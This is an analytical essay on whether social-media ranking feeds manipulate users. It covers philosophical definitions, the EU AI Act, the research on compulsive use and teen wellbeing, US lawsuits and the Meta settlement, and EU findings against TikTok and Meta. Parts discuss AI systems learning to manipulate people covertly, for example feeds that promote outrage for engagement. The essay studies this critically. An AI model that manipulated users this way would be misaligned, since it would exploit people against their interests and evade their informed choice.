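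All four cases probably count as manipulation. The company would keep autoplay whether or not it told anyone why the next video was worth watching, and the advertiser picked the moment the woman was most likely to buy. The health agency cares about people's reasons for getting vaccinated, but it chose the button's position because people tap there. Klenk makes the same point about parents who use whatever works on a small child.

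Learned outrage was a problem for the original definition because a ranking system has no aims. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) addresses this by replacing aims with functions. It also renames carelessness "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care. For example, the function of YouTube's system for choosing the next video is to keep people watching, and it chooses videos regardless of whether they give people a reason to watch.

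This definition is broad enough to cover most selling. A father who sings his baby to sleep would also be manipulating the baby. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. His position is consistent, but it means that showing a feed is manipulative does little to show that anything is wrong with it.

### Influence that leads to mistakes

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause.

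Nagging doesn't fit this definition well. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging and buys them a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. Noggle therefore proposed in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and counted acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. The nagged parent makes this kind of mistake by buying the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea.

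Noggle's view has the advantage of distinguishing between users of the same feature. Autoplay manipulates a student who thinks she should be asleep but keeps watching, but not her flatmate, who wants to see the next episode. The low-mood advertisement manipulates the woman if it persuades her that a diet will cure her unhappiness, or if she buys the plan against her better judgement. The vaccine button probably manipulates few people, because booking a vaccination isn't a mistake for most of them.

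Learned outrage is harder to judge. The 1996 definition requires an attempt, and nobody made one. Even without that requirement, we would have to know whether the anger was a mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether to judge this by the influencer's standards or by objective ones. If we use the influencer's standards, a sincere conspiracy theorist who terrifies people isn't manipulating them, because he thinks they should be terrified. A regulator using objective standards would have to decide which political anger was justified.

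### Influence that occurs because it bypasses reason

In "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp and three co-authors try to define manipulation without mentioning intentions. The definition can't simply be influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, because some influences do that without being manipulative. In their example, Daniel has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. He sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he longs for a drink. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but hasn't manipulated him.

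Pepp and colleagues therefore add that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to affect people in this way helps explain why it occurs. The stranger's appearance doesn't meet this condition, because the stranger would look the same whatever effect that had on Daniel.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, applies the idea to an invented Instagram algorithm. The algorithm learns to show videos urging insurrection, along with gun advertisements, because both sympathetic and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer did not expect this. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they make people watch more than they would rationally choose to, so it manipulates them.

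Learned outrage is nearly the same case, but one step needs evidence. The system favours angry posts because they get responses, which is manipulative only if the posts get those responses by bypassing people's reasoning. If users, on reflection, want to read about the scandals that anger them, the system has only learned what they want. Researchers could ask people which posts they would choose to see, then check whether they respond most to angry posts they said they didn't want.

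Autoplay, the advertisement and the button all seem to meet the condition, since someone chose each for its effect on people who aren't thinking carefully. The button would no longer meet it if we added, as the philosopher Anne Barnhill does, that manipulative influence typically works against the person's interests. Some addition like this seems necessary, because few of us would say that a newborn manipulates adults by having large eyes, even though babies' eyes may have evolved to be large partly because this makes adults want to care for them.

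### Four features to look for in AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a single definition. They identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and ask how to measure each one in an AI system:

- **Incentives:** the system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training.
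- **Intent:** the system intends an influence if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that influence serves its objective. It doesn't need a human-like mind.
- **Covertness:** this is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** one test is whether people would have been better off without the influence.

An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Requiring intent helps separate a systematic pattern from a fluke. As with user tampering, one test is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The outrage system would probably pass, since after retraining it would stop favouring angry posts if they no longer got responses. But this shows only that it pursues responses, not that it plans to change people. A clearer case of such planning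 is a system that accepts fewer clicks now to make someone easier to engage later.

Some manipulation is open, although Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for it. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The low-mood advertisement is a counterexample. The woman may read the label, resent it and buy the diet plan anyway. She didn't agree to the influence, but nobody coerced her, because she could have closed the app.

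The table sets out how each approach applies to the four cases.

| Approach | Autoplay | Learned outrage | Low-mood advertisement | Vaccine button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably not manipulative | Not manipulative, because nobody intends it | Not manipulative if she understands the label | Probably manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative, perhaps justifiably |
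| Inducing mistakes (Noggle) | Manipulative for viewers who think they should stop | Unclear | Probably manipulative | Probably not manipulative |
| Occurs because it bypasses reason (Pepp and colleagues) | Manipulative | Manipulative if that is how angry posts get responses | Manipulative | Probably manipulative |
| Features present (Carroll and colleagues) | Intent in the designers, harm to some viewers | Incentive and covertness; intent and harm uncertain | Incentive and probable harm, little covertness | Some covertness, no obvious harm |

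Each case counts as manipulation under some definitions but not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is wrong. This is good advice for feeds. The low-mood advertisement seems wrong because someone takes advantage of a woman's misery, whether or not that counts as manipulation. The complaint about autoplay is that viewers need to make an effort to stop but not to carry on.

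Researchers also disagree about how wrong manipulation is. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a 2019 reply, objects that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so critics need evidence that technology reduces autonomy. Manipulation can even support a person's own decision. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend guilt-trips her into not going back. The friend has probably done the right thing, though an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked.

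### Can something without intentions manipulate?

The main objection to saying that feeds manipulate people is that software doesn't intend anything. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something, while showing too little concern for them as someone who makes their own choices. Kate Manne allows the motive to be unconscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, without realising that she wants them to feel guilty. But software has no mind, so it can't have even an unconscious motive. If Baron and Manne are right, the people harmed by learned outrage were manipulated only if someone at the company manipulated them.

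*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* rejects that solution because the engineer it describes had no idea what the algorithm would do, but that reason is inadequate. As Carroll and colleagues describe Baron's view, manipulators needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate. They need only intend a result and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that tells a system to maximise responses and never checks how it gets them could meet that standard. The first company to build such a feed might have pleaded ignorance, but that excuse is much weaker now that platforms have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower.

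Pepp and colleagues offer three replies that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. The first is their definition of manipulation, which leaves out intentions. The second is that talk of manipulative machines may be loose but useful, as when detectives say a crime scene "suggests" a struggle. The third, which they find most promising, is to ask what we need the concept for and adopt the version that best serves that purpose. If the purpose is to prevent harm, a concept that doesn't require intent has an advantage, because regulators can study an influence and what sustains it more easily than they can establish what engineers intended.

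This last reply works well for regulation but less well for blame. We blame those who could have understood what they were doing and acted differently, and a ranking system isn't among them. If regulators call the algorithm the manipulator, the company may use that to avoid blame. The Cardiff essay avoids this problem by arguing that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms.

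### Hypernudges

A nudge is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, intended to steer their choice without removing any options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous. The vaccine button is an old-fashioned nudge because it is the same for everyone and stays in one place.

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that use large amounts of data to continually adapt what each person sees to that person's behaviour. A hypernudge also sends data about the person back to whoever runs the system, who can use the whole population's behaviour to adjust everyone's choices.

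Suppose the app turns the vaccine button into a hypernudge. It finds that one man ignores the button in the morning but taps almost anything after midnight, so it starts showing him the button at 12:30 a.m. It tries five wordings on people like him and keeps the most successful, "Most of your neighbours have booked". A month later it switches to a different time and wording. No engineer chose any of this for him, and he can't easily find out that his sister sees something else.

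Such methods make manipulation harder to police. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that companies may generate so many versions of a message that they can't monitor them all or recover them later. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement, but that test makes little sense if the company aimed the advertisement at one individual at one moment.

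A hypernudge isn't a further kind of manipulation, and it can even help people reason. For example, the app might learn when the man has time to read and show him the evidence about the vaccine then. The worry is that a reward based only on bookings would not favour this over reaching him after midnight. How seriously any one user should take this worry also depends on how much difference personal targeting makes.

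### Single acts of influence and the power behind them

Benn and Lazar think critics focus too much on what feeds and targeted advertisements do to individual users. They distinguish "interactional" objections, which concern wrongs to particular people, from "structural" objections, which concern who holds power and effects that are small for each person but large in total. They argue that the structural objections are stronger.

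Benn and Lazar first argue that manipulation is more serious for its victim when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a much worse choice. Targeted advertising is usually mild by both measures. Each advertisement has little chance of changing what someone does, the product is often trivial, and people are harder to sway when more is at stake. Benn and Lazar add that a manipulator with a small chance of success shows less disrespect than one who is sure to succeed. For these reasons, most individuals have only a weak complaint about being targeted.

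Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to work on any one person but reliably shifts a group. Suppose five million voters see a message that has a 1 in 500 chance of making each of them switch from one candidate to the other. On average 10,000 voters switch, which changes the gap between the candidates by 20,000 votes and could decide a close election. Benn and Lazar are most troubled that this gives so much power to so few people, and that only the companies know how well it works. Even failed manipulation can do damage, because people who believe that their opponents are being manipulated have little reason to argue with them.

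One strength of this argument is that it applies to learned outrage without anyone having to find an intention. It also explains why we might mind the vaccine button less. The health agency answers to an elected government, while the company that decides what else may go at the top of the feed answers mainly to its owners.

But Benn and Lazar underrate individual complaints. Even when the average chance of success is low, it can be high for a few people, and the low-mood advertisement is designed to find them. Benn and Lazar treat advertisements aimed at depressed users as extreme cases, and accept that people whose view of the world has been transformed by their feeds have suffered serious manipulation. On a large platform, even rare cases add up to many people. The point about disrespect is also weaker for a company than for a lone manipulator, because a company that sends a message to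 five million people can be almost certain of succeeding with thousands of them.

Also, the structural objection is about unaccountable power more than manipulation. Newspaper owners have long been able to shift elections by small margins, sometimes with good arguments. Even if a feed influenced people only by showing them excellent arguments, one company's control over which arguments they saw would still be a concern. Benn and Lazar have a strong case against such power, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular feed manipulates its users. They acknowledge that their objection also makes remedies harder to find, since requiring companies to promote reliable information would give them still more power over what people believe.

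### The European ban on manipulative AI

Lawmakers have had to act without an agreed definition of manipulation. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

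The word "purposefully" seems to exclude outrage that a feed has learned to promote, though the phrase about effects suggests otherwise. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which appeared before the law was final, proposed identifying purposeful techniques by a system's incentives, intent and covertness. Under that test, a systematic pattern of manipulation could count as purposeful even if no person planned it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, also accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it.

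Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, so a label is no defence. The low-mood advertisement might fall under the ban if the woman were a teenager, or if she had depression severe enough to count as a disability. The ban would probably not cover an ordinary adult having a bad week.

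Most feeds seem to fall outside both bans because of the thresholds for harm and causation. A viewer may lose half an hour of sleep to autoplay, which is hardly significant harm. Learned outrage might considerably damage public debate, but a regulator would have to connect it to particular distortions of behaviour and the harm that followed. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not in themselves manipulative.

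The 15-year-old girl whose app led her to starvation diaries has a better case, because she is young and the harm is serious. A regulator would still have to show that the app exploited a vulnerability due to her age, and that this distorted her behaviour in a way that harmed her.

Since August 2025, companies that breach Article 5 have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 that year. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, may be more useful against features like autoplay. It bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, and doesn't require proof of significant harm.

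## Compulsive use and wellbeing: the evidence and the court cases

Unlike regulators enforcing Europe's Digital Services Act, Americans who sue over feeds usually have to show that an app injured someone. Their cases have therefore drawn judges and juries into an unsettled scientific dispute.

People on both sides of that dispute often treat three separate claims as one: that people use feeds more than they want to, that using them lowers wellbeing, and that ranking or some other design feature is the cause. Each can be true without the others. For example, a man may scroll for an hour longer than he meant to every night without becoming less happy, and a girl may feel worse after seeing photographs of a party she wasn't invited to, whatever order the app shows them in.

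### Using apps more than one wants to

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

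To test for habit, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, the gap shrank to 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes over the following three. This lasting gap suggests that use is partly habit, since an effect of the money alone would have ended with the payments.

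Another random group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. This tested for self-control problems, because people who are content with how long they scroll have little reason to block their own access. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so someone who hit one usually couldn't cancel it on the spot. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks.

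Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, if self-control problems disappeared for good. This is more than double the 22 minutes they measured directly, because in the model each day's restraint also weakens the next day's habit. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade.

The participants correctly predicted that the payments would still affect their use after the payments ended. Yet when they learned three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, they hardly cut back beforehand, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn. They cut back only 12% as much as the model predicts for people who take their own habits fully into account.

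The experiment recruited volunteers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and began early in the coronavirus pandemic. Its surveys also guided people through choosing limits to match their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The total for unwanted time includes web browsers, so not all of it was spent on feeds. In a June 2026 summary of the work for policymakers, Allcott and colleagues estimated that addiction drives about one-third of social media use.

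Psychologists and doctors usually mean something more severe by "addiction". Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American Instagram users and found that 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Most of the others who thought they were addicted probably had a strong habit. The economists' finding doesn't depend on which word is used, because a habit can still waste a lot of someone's time. The word matters more in court, because "addiction" suggests that users couldn't stop scrolling, while a company can argue that they chose to continue.

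People may also use an app they dislike because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But if they left too, the average user would have paid $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the app existed.

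A student in this position stays on TikTok because leaving by herself would cut her off from her friends, not because she lacks self-control. She is better off than if she quit alone, but worse off than if nobody had it. A tool for limiting her own screen time wouldn't change this. We also can't tell from the students' answers whether they dislike the ranking, the videos or the pressure to keep up.

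### What happens when people quit

Researchers usually test whether an app affects wellbeing by paying people to stop using it. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections and asked how much they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They then paid a random subset of the 61% who would do it for less than $102. Those who deactivated reported that their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news, and many used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

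A much larger study, conducted with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 presidential election, covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first week. The results for emotional wellbeing were published in 2025. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

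| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 of the 2,743 recruited | No Facebook for four weeks | Wellbeing up 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | No Facebook for six weeks rather than one | Emotional state up 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | No Instagram for six weeks rather than one | Emotional state up 0.041 standard deviations |
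| *Digital Addiction* | About 2,000 | Payment for using six apps less | Better concentration; no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression |

The last row is a good reason to distinguish unwanted use from unhappiness. Allcott and colleagues paid participants to cut back, and those participants said they lost less sleep to their phones and procrastinated less. Their use also came closer to what they considered ideal. Their overall wellbeing score rose, but mainly because they could concentrate better.

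Participants in such experiments know that they have quit, and some may report feeling better because they expect to. The 2018 study also excluded anyone who wanted to be paid $102 or more to leave, and those people may have had the most to lose from leaving. Two 2025 reviews that pooled smaller experiments produced different results. One, covering ten studies and 4,674 people, found no significant effect of abstaining on mood or life satisfaction, while the other, covering 32 trials, found a small improvement.

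An average effect, like average time on an app, can hide a few people who are badly affected. The average would also be 0.06 if 5% of users improved by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed. In the 2020 study, the Instagram effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison as a main test, so the result is tentative and worth following up. All the participants were adults, though the fiercest argument is about children.

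### The dispute over teenagers

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness since the early 2010s. In American government surveys, the share of teenage girls who had suffered major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt points out that rates rose around the same time in other English-speaking countries, soon after teenagers moved their social lives onto phones. On his account, phones deprive children of sleep, attention and time with friends, and addict some of them.

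Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects of this size and found none, or small and mixed ones. Most of the data are correlational, and she thinks the influence may partly run the other way, because young people who are already struggling use social media more or use it differently. She also lists other possible causes, including economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic.

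Much of the argument is about how to interpret the correlations between technology use and wellbeing. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this mixes social media with television and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone between 0.15 and 0.20. At 0.20, a girl whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have worse mental health than about 58% of girls. If social media caused all of that difference, the harm would be serious.

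Studies that follow the same children over time give some indication of whether social media use comes before depressive symptoms, but their results differ. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use went up, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. But University of Manchester researchers followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

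Haidt has a good answer to the small effects found in experiments. If one girl leaves Instagram while her friends stay, she loses touch with them, which may cancel any benefit. Bursztyn's students described the same trap. The effect could be quite different if a girl's whole year group left, but an experiment that pays scattered individuals to quit can't measure that.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided the problem by using Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared students' mental health at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the best evidence that a social network can harm a whole community of young people, although it concerns college students using a website that hardly resembles TikTok. Orben is also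 co-leading a trial in Bradford, England, designed to limit app use for whole year groups at once.

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Later studies give little reason to overturn that conclusion. They are more consistent with a small average effect, and a larger one for some girls, than with either Haidt's explanation of the whole rise or the view that social media is harmless.

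### Whole apps and their ranking systems

Almost none of this research is about ranking. Someone who deactivates Instagram gives up the ranked feed along with her friends' photographs, her messages, the like counts, the notifications and the hour a day she spent on them. If she then feels better, any of these could be the reason.

The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges complicates the case against ranking, because most of the colleges got Facebook before it introduced its News Feed in September 2006. Students used the site then to look up one another's profiles. Any harm to them probably came from comparing themselves with other students. Ranking might have made this worse later, for example by promoting the most flattering photographs, but it wasn't needed for the harm to begin.

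A large experiment on X switched adults between the ranked and chronological feeds, changing nothing else, and found no detectable effect on their wellbeing. There are no comparable experiments on teenagers, or on video apps that depend much more on recommendations. There is slightly better evidence that other design features prolong use. When University of Chicago researchers had some of 76 Netflix users turn off autoplay, those users' viewing sessions became shorter.

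According to a filing that plaintiffs' lawyers made public in November 2025, Meta's own deactivation study found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and the company then ended the project. Meta says the study's method was flawed. This study also tested the whole app, so it doesn't strengthen the case against ranking. It is more relevant to what the company could have foreseen and whether its public assurances were honest.

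### Why the lawsuits are about design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. If a girl becomes ill after watching starvation diaries, her parents generally can't sue the app for carrying them. For years the law defeated most lawsuits over harmful posts.

Lawyers for families therefore compare apps to badly made products. They argue that the company is at fault for its own design choices, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, late-night notifications and weak age checks, which they say would be dangerous whatever users posted. An important precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), brought by the parents of two boys who died with a friend in a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. A federal appeals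 court let the parents sue because their claim concerned a filter that Snap had built and did not depend on anyone's post.

Judges have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends to feeds. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, refused to treat the apps as products in the strict legal sense but allowed claims that the companies had designed them negligently. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each feature separately. She allowed claims about poor parental controls and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time, but held that Section 230 blocked design claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

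Another federal appeals court took nearly the opposite view in 2024. TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. The judges held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. That reasoning gives companies another defence, because the First Amendment protects expression from government interference. Platforms would like their rankings to count as other people's speech under Section 230 and as their own under the First Amendment, but it is hard to see how both can be right.

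### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Lawyers had picked her case as a test for many similar ones.

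California's rule on causation suits cases of indirect harm quite well. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's injuries, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and it could find that it was even if the injuries had other causes. Meta's lawyers blamed her difficult home life, but under the rule both explanations could be true. Her own decisions to keep scrolling also did not end the companies' responsibility.

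The verdict is weak evidence about social media in general. Jurors decided what was more likely than not in one person's life, and nobody can observe how that life would have gone without Instagram. If social media badly harms one teenager in a hundred, a correct verdict for that teenager is consistent with studies that find a tiny average effect. A sympathetic jury could also reach the same verdict about someone who would have become ill anyway.

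Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, asked the trial court to throw out the verdict, and a judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Their next option is to appeal, and the main issue would likely be whether design can be separated from content. The money matters little to either company. Meta's share, about $4.2 million, is roughly eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. Losing an appeal would matter far more, because many other plaintiffs would rely on the ruling.

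### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

State governments have won much larger sums. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 and won at trial, and a court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address children's mental health. The case was only partly about feeds, because the state mainly alleged that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual predators.

Most other states pursued Meta together in federal court. They alleged that the company had built features to keep children on its apps, misled the public about the risks, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The second and third allegations don't require proof that Instagram made anyone depressed. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) announced that Meta had failed to have the case dismissed before trial. The trial began on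 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later.

The settlement covers 48 states, according to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center. New Mexico and Florida are not part of it, and Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts". Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the day it was announced, after pressing the lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denies the allegations and any liability. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

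Meta puts the cost of the agreement at up to about $18 billion over ten years. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) uses the agreement's payment schedules to calculate a maximum of $17.2 billion, of which $12.2 billion is guaranteed. Even at the higher figure, the average annual cost would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

For users under 18, the main changes are these:

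- Instagram and Facebook together are limited to two hours a day, excluding messages and videos of at least 22 minutes.
- The apps stop working between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messages and settings.
- Like counts disappear, along with filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and Meta must remind them of the option every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off.

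Only a parent can loosen the time limit or the night block. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies and assess how well the measures work.

Most of these terms limit how long teenagers use the apps. Only the chronological feed, which is optional, changes the ranking. Putting time limits first is reasonable given the evidence, because a two-hour limit affects only the heaviest users, who are the most likely to be harmed, and experiments have at least shown that limits reduce use. But the limits will miss some teenagers. Meta may at first mistake as many as 10% or 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, depending on the method it uses to estimate ages.

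Teenagers can also switch to other platforms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes this point and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta pays about 30% of the money only if those rivals accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments, and the agreement also requires Snap to accept the time limits. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block starts at 10 p.m.

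Tying the terms to what rivals do is sensible, but it gives Meta mixed incentives. If its rivals don't join for ten years, Meta keeps about $5 billion. If they do join, it pays that money but no longer competes against apps that teenagers can use all night.

The auditor's reports may be useful to researchers. Meta must hand over data on how teenagers respond to the pauses that will interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes. If the company leaves its old settings in place in Florida and New Mexico, researchers could also compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring states. This would test limits on whole groups of friends, which the deactivation experiments could not do.

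### Objections to the lawsuits

Some critics think the courts are acting before the science is settled. Psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction, and the World Health Organization recognises a disorder for gaming but not for social media use. This is a strong objection to a lawyer telling a jury that Instagram works like nicotine, but a weaker one to the claim that companies knowingly built features that keep people on an app longer than they want. The evidence for that claim is fairly good.

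Others object that the distinction between design and content is an illusion. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked on it, even with the same endless scroll, autoplay and notifications. He concludes that lawsuits over design are really about speech, and that companies will respond by removing lawful posts that might upset someone, including posts that help people.

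Design can still affect how much people use a product, even though Masnick's example shows that it can't hook anyone without interesting content. The limit-setting tool in *Digital Addiction* cut people's use by 16% without altering any posts, and turning off autoplay on Netflix left the same films available. Time limits and autoplay are therefore fairly easy cases for the design theory. Ranking is much harder, because a court that punishes a company for its ranking comes close to punishing it for the content it showed.

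In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. If judges later treat such feeds differently, a company that ranks purely for engagement would have less protection than one that also promotes posts it thinks are worthwhile.

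The settlement raises similar doubts. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, describes the worry that the states won concessions that would have failed constitutional review if a law or a court had imposed them. A government that ordered a newspaper to lock out 17-year-olds after two hours would almost certainly lose in court, but a company may agree to limits that no legislature could impose. Critics fear that officials will use the threat of huge damages to get round the Constitution. The agreement also burdens adults. Meta will treat new users as teenagers if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days, whatever age they give, so adults who want the ordinary app will have to let Meta check their age.

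### The European cases

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can break the law by ignoring a serious risk, so the European Commission doesn't have to show that an app injured anyone in particular. The Commission can also challenge ranking directly, because companies must include their recommender systems in these assessments.

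It has used these powers three times against designs it considers addictive or harmful. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok, saying that endless scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), names endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems". The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, add real breaks and base its recommendations less on engagement, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). Meta replied that the findings leave out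 what it has done to protect teenagers.

The most recent finding, from 6 November 2026, concerns how TikTok ranks videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The same pattern led a 15-year-old from workout videos to starvation diaries. The Commission treats the sequence as the problem, even if each video is acceptable on its own. TikTok rejects the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

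Under the European approach, the Commission does not have to prove what caused one person's illness, which is the hardest problem in the American cases. But it still has to show that the risk is real and that the companies' precautions fall short, and the research on ranking supports its case less than the research on time limits does. According to Verfassungsblog, the legal basis of the July finding is contestable, and the announcement is better understood as strategy and symbolism. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

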